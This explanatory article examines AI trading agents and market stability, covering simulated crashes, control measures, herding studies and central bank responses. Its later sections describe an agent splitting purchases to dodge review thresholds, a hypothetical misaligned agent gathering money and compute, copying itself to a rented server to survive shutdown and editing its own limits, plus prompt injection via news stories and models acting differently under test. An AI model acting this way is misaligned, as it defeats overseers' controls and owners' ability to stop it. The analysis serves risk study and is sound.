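
| | Fake headline | Someone else sells 120,000 shares | Larger crash that starts elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| With a second source required for news | 0.1 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| With hard limits | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| With an automatic halt | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
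| With the halt and hard limits | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

The automatic halt freezes agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp price fall within a minute. The hard limits cap each agent's holding at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3%. Both use prices and positions, which a broker can see, and neither requires interpreting the news or waiting for the model.

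The loss limit works because it leaves the agent holding its shares. Replacing it with an ordinary stop-loss, which sells after a 3% loss, turned 400 of 450 shocks into price falls of more than half. Each round of sales pushed more agents past their thresholds, much as portfolio insurance endangered many funds even though it was meant to protect each one that used it. A limit outside the model can therefore be worse than no limit if it forces everyone to sell.

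Limit Up-Limit Down did not pause trading in any of 300 runs after the fake headline, because the agents sold slowly enough to drag down the five-minute average price it relies on.

The estimate of how many agents it takes to cause a crash is much less reliable than the comparison of controls. Each simulated agent holds $30,000 of a single stock. If real accounts held $500 each, all in that stock, it would take 24,000 of them to own as many shares as 400 simulated agents. When the researchers let agents decide at different intervals, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, while 600 caused one in 97%. The halt and hard limits worked in every variation tested, but the halt also stopped 400 Gemini-like agents an average of 2.4 times an hour when nothing was wrong.

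### Less herding, more similar mistakes

Experiments on whether language models herd seem to contradict each other. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper, repeated a laboratory experiment, replacing its 32 finance professionals with four language models. An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and also sees the earlier trades and the price. In the simplest version, the price rises from 50 to 70 if the first trader buys. A second trader whose signal points to 0 should then value the asset at 50 and sell rather than copy the first.

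The models traded on their private signals in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, while the professionals did so in 46% to 51%. The models disregarded their signals in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. Hansen and Lee think wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between price and value. The remaining trading was more similar among more capable models. Models from the same company weren't significantly more alike than models from different ones, so spreading money across several AI providers may not reduce this similarity much.

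This similarity creates the same risk as a shared model on Aladdin. If *N* traders each have an error with variance *σ*², and any two errors have correlation *ρ*, then

variance of the average error = (1 − *ρ*)*σ*² ÷ *N* + *ρσ*²

Adding traders shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. In the experiment, about half of a single model's variance remained however many models the researchers combined. With a correlation of one half, the average of the 100 estimates in the Aladdin example would typically be off by about 2.1 points, compared with 0.3 for independent models and 3 for a single shared one.

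The evidence that similarity grows with capability comes from 21 pairs drawn from only seven models. Because the same models appear in several pairs, the link is less certain than the reported statistics suggest.

The researchers also simulated a market, in which language-model traders with sound information kept the price closer to the asset's value than random traders did. They then showed every model eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When models did all the trading, pricing errors rose to five to seven times those in a market of random traders. The comments also told the models to trade on the lower estimate, so part of this result may come from the models following instructions.

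The two studies are compatible because they test different things. Suppose 100 agents each receive a separate signal that is right 70% of the time. If they all trust their signals, about 70 trade in the right direction. If they instead all receive the same signal, they all trade the same way without copying each other, and 30% of the time all 100 are wrong. Trusting its own information makes an agent less likely to follow a crowd, but it doesn't prevent shared mistakes when everyone has the same information. The quantitative funds of August 2007 had a similar problem, since they found the same patterns in the same data.

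Hansen and Lee say they did not study the effects of many investors using similar models, but one of their variations hints at the problem. The models apparently shared a weakness: they made very few rational decisions when Hansen and Lee reversed the usual colours so that red meant good news.

In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models kept prices near fundamental value in an experimental market where people usually create bubbles, but their final portfolios were more alike than people's. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the smallest model produced the most efficient and most human-like markets. That study also found that prices among language models can settle above the competitive level without collusion, so regulators looking for learned collusion can't treat high prices alone as proof.

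AI agents acting together have not yet caused a documented market crash, but simpler systems still amplify price falls. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) says that leveraged exchange-traded funds recently did this in South Korea. To keep its leverage constant, such a fund has to sell after a fall, as portfolio insurers did.

Firms' AI systems could also fail at the same time if they share a supplier. The UK firms in the October survey relied on outside companies for 53% of their most important AI systems, and three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships they reported, according to 凤凰网.

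### What central banks are doing

In *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She argued that regulators now have to ask whether the financial system can "observe and contain" the behaviour of AI models, as well as whether each firm uses them properly. She suggested exploring whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals, and whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading if faulty models cause a meltdown.

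A market-wide switch would be useful as a last resort, but it would also stop the human buyers who might end the crash. In FARSIGHT's simulations, halting only the agents was enough. A real exchange would need to know which orders came from agents to do that. India's exchanges already tag orders from registered algorithms.

The Bank of England is studying herding with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) will compare asset managers run by language models with ones that follow fixed rules in a simulated market, and aims to find out what makes their decisions more or less alike. It had published no results as of the BIS's June update. In April, the Bank of England cited work of this kind when it rejected a parliamentary committee's complaint that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, according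 to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

By November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee was publicly discussing misalignment, in which an agent acts against its developers' and users' intentions. It expected this risk to increase as agents took on more complex tasks with less human involvement. It called for strong access controls, monitoring and rigorous testing, including by the UK's AI Security Institute. The committee acknowledged that the UK's rules for critical outside suppliers would only partly address the risks from frontier AI.

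Business Quarter adds that the committee thought agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each agent worked as intended. The committee considered the use of agents in systemically important functions still limited. Firms must start reporting their important suppliers in March 2027, so regulators will know more about the suppliers that firms share.

### Where trading is a poor guide

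A trading algorithm can send, change and cancel orders, and do little else. A firm can list those actions in advance and put a limit on each. A general agent might also write emails, hire a contractor, sign up for a service or write a program, so a firm would struggle to list every action that needs a limit.

Results also take longer to judge for general agents than for trading systems. A simple count of shares would have exposed Knight's error almost immediately, but a company that lets an agent negotiate its office leases might not discover for years that the terms were bad.

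General agents also usually operate without anything like a clearing house. A futures trader who buys too much has to deposit more money, whatever the trader's reasons. If an agent orders $1 million of equipment from each of ten suppliers, the orders may go through without anyone adding them up or asking for a deposit. Other fields have partial substitutes. Wang and Saxena point to hospital software that blocks out-of-range doses, and to the transaction limits and fraud checks that apply to every payment, whether a person or an agent makes it.

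The biggest difference is that a capable agent may understand the limits set on it and look for a way around them, whereas Knight's router could only break a limit by accident. Suppose a company reviews every purchase above $10,000, and its agent needs to buy $90,000 of equipment. An agent that has read the policy could place ten orders of $9,000. It needn't intend to deceive anyone, because splitting the order may be the quickest way to finish the job. A limit on the running total would catch this, but only if every purchase goes through the same system.

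### An agent that wants resources

Some AI researchers worry that a misaligned AI would try to acquire money, computing power and influence, because these are useful for almost any goal. Markets offer some evidence on how far it could get by directing other people's money.

Suppose an agent manages a $10 million fund and is secretly trying to get computers that only it controls. If it can only trade, it can spend the whole fund on shares in a cloud company, but the fund owns the shares and the agent still can't rent a server. It could pass money to an accomplice through deliberately losing trades, though the losses would show up in the fund's accounts.

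The agent's better option is to do the job well. If it doubled the fund and attracted another $80 million from investors, it would direct $100 million without having broken any rule. Most financial controls respond to losses, and margin rules let a successful trader hold more. The owners could still shut the agent down, but they would be reluctant to stop something that had made them so much money. Renaissance's scientists were angry when Simons overrode a profitable system for two days.

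Even then, a custodian would hold the assets, brokers would limit borrowing, and the clearing house would require margin. These barriers don't depend on the agent's goals, so they should work on a misaligned system as well as on a faulty one. But they weaken as the agent gains other powers.

An agent with a payment account can rent servers directly. If it has authority to sign contracts, it can commit money that the fund will owe later, and switching off the agent doesn't cancel a three-year lease. If the agent holds the keys to crypto assets, no custodian is involved, and crypto transfers are final.

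Access to code may matter most, because an agent that can change its own software may be able to change its limits. Some prototypes that Wang and Saxena examined already don't fully separate the model from the software around it. ContestTrade runs code written by the model directly on its operator's computer, so instructions hidden in a news story could end up running there. A data tool in FinRobot can reveal an access key to the model when a download fails.

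An agent with all of these powers could in principle rent a server, install a freely downloadable model on it and keep paying the bill. Disabling the original agent would not stop the copy. But the copy would still need a bank or crypto account that nobody had frozen, and suppliers willing to deal with it, so banks' identity checks would remain a serious obstacle.

### How well markets have contained delegation

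The case for optimism is that markets let software place most orders and still kept its failures fairly brief. Knight's malfunction lasted 45 minutes, and its owners bore most of the cost. Regulators and exchanges didn't need to understand every trading program to limit what it could do. Wang and Saxena rate seven fields on six risks, such as irreversible actions and harm that arrives faster than people can review it, and only trading rates high on all six. This suggests that controls good enough for trading might work elsewhere. But the ratings are their own judgement, and they rate each field separately, whereas a general agent can move between fields.

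The case for concern rests on people who tried to escape their limits, which most of this software did not do. These people are a better guide to an agent that understands its limits, and they were often caught late. US authorities charged Sarao almost five years after the Flash Crash. Wu allegedly altered approved models at Two Sigma over 21 months. Archegos built $120 billion of positions while each of its banks saw only part of them.

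An agent might be easier to catch than any of them, because a firm can record everything it reads and writes, and can test it thousands of times before giving it money. But those tests are useful only if the agent behaves the same way outside them, and Breeden noted evidence that some models don't.

Markets provide good evidence that outside limits can contain faulty software, but much weaker evidence that they can contain software that tries to evade them. The limits are strongest for large firms that trade through brokers and clearing houses. A small business that connects an agent to its bank account, email and website has no clearing house to add up the agent's commitments.
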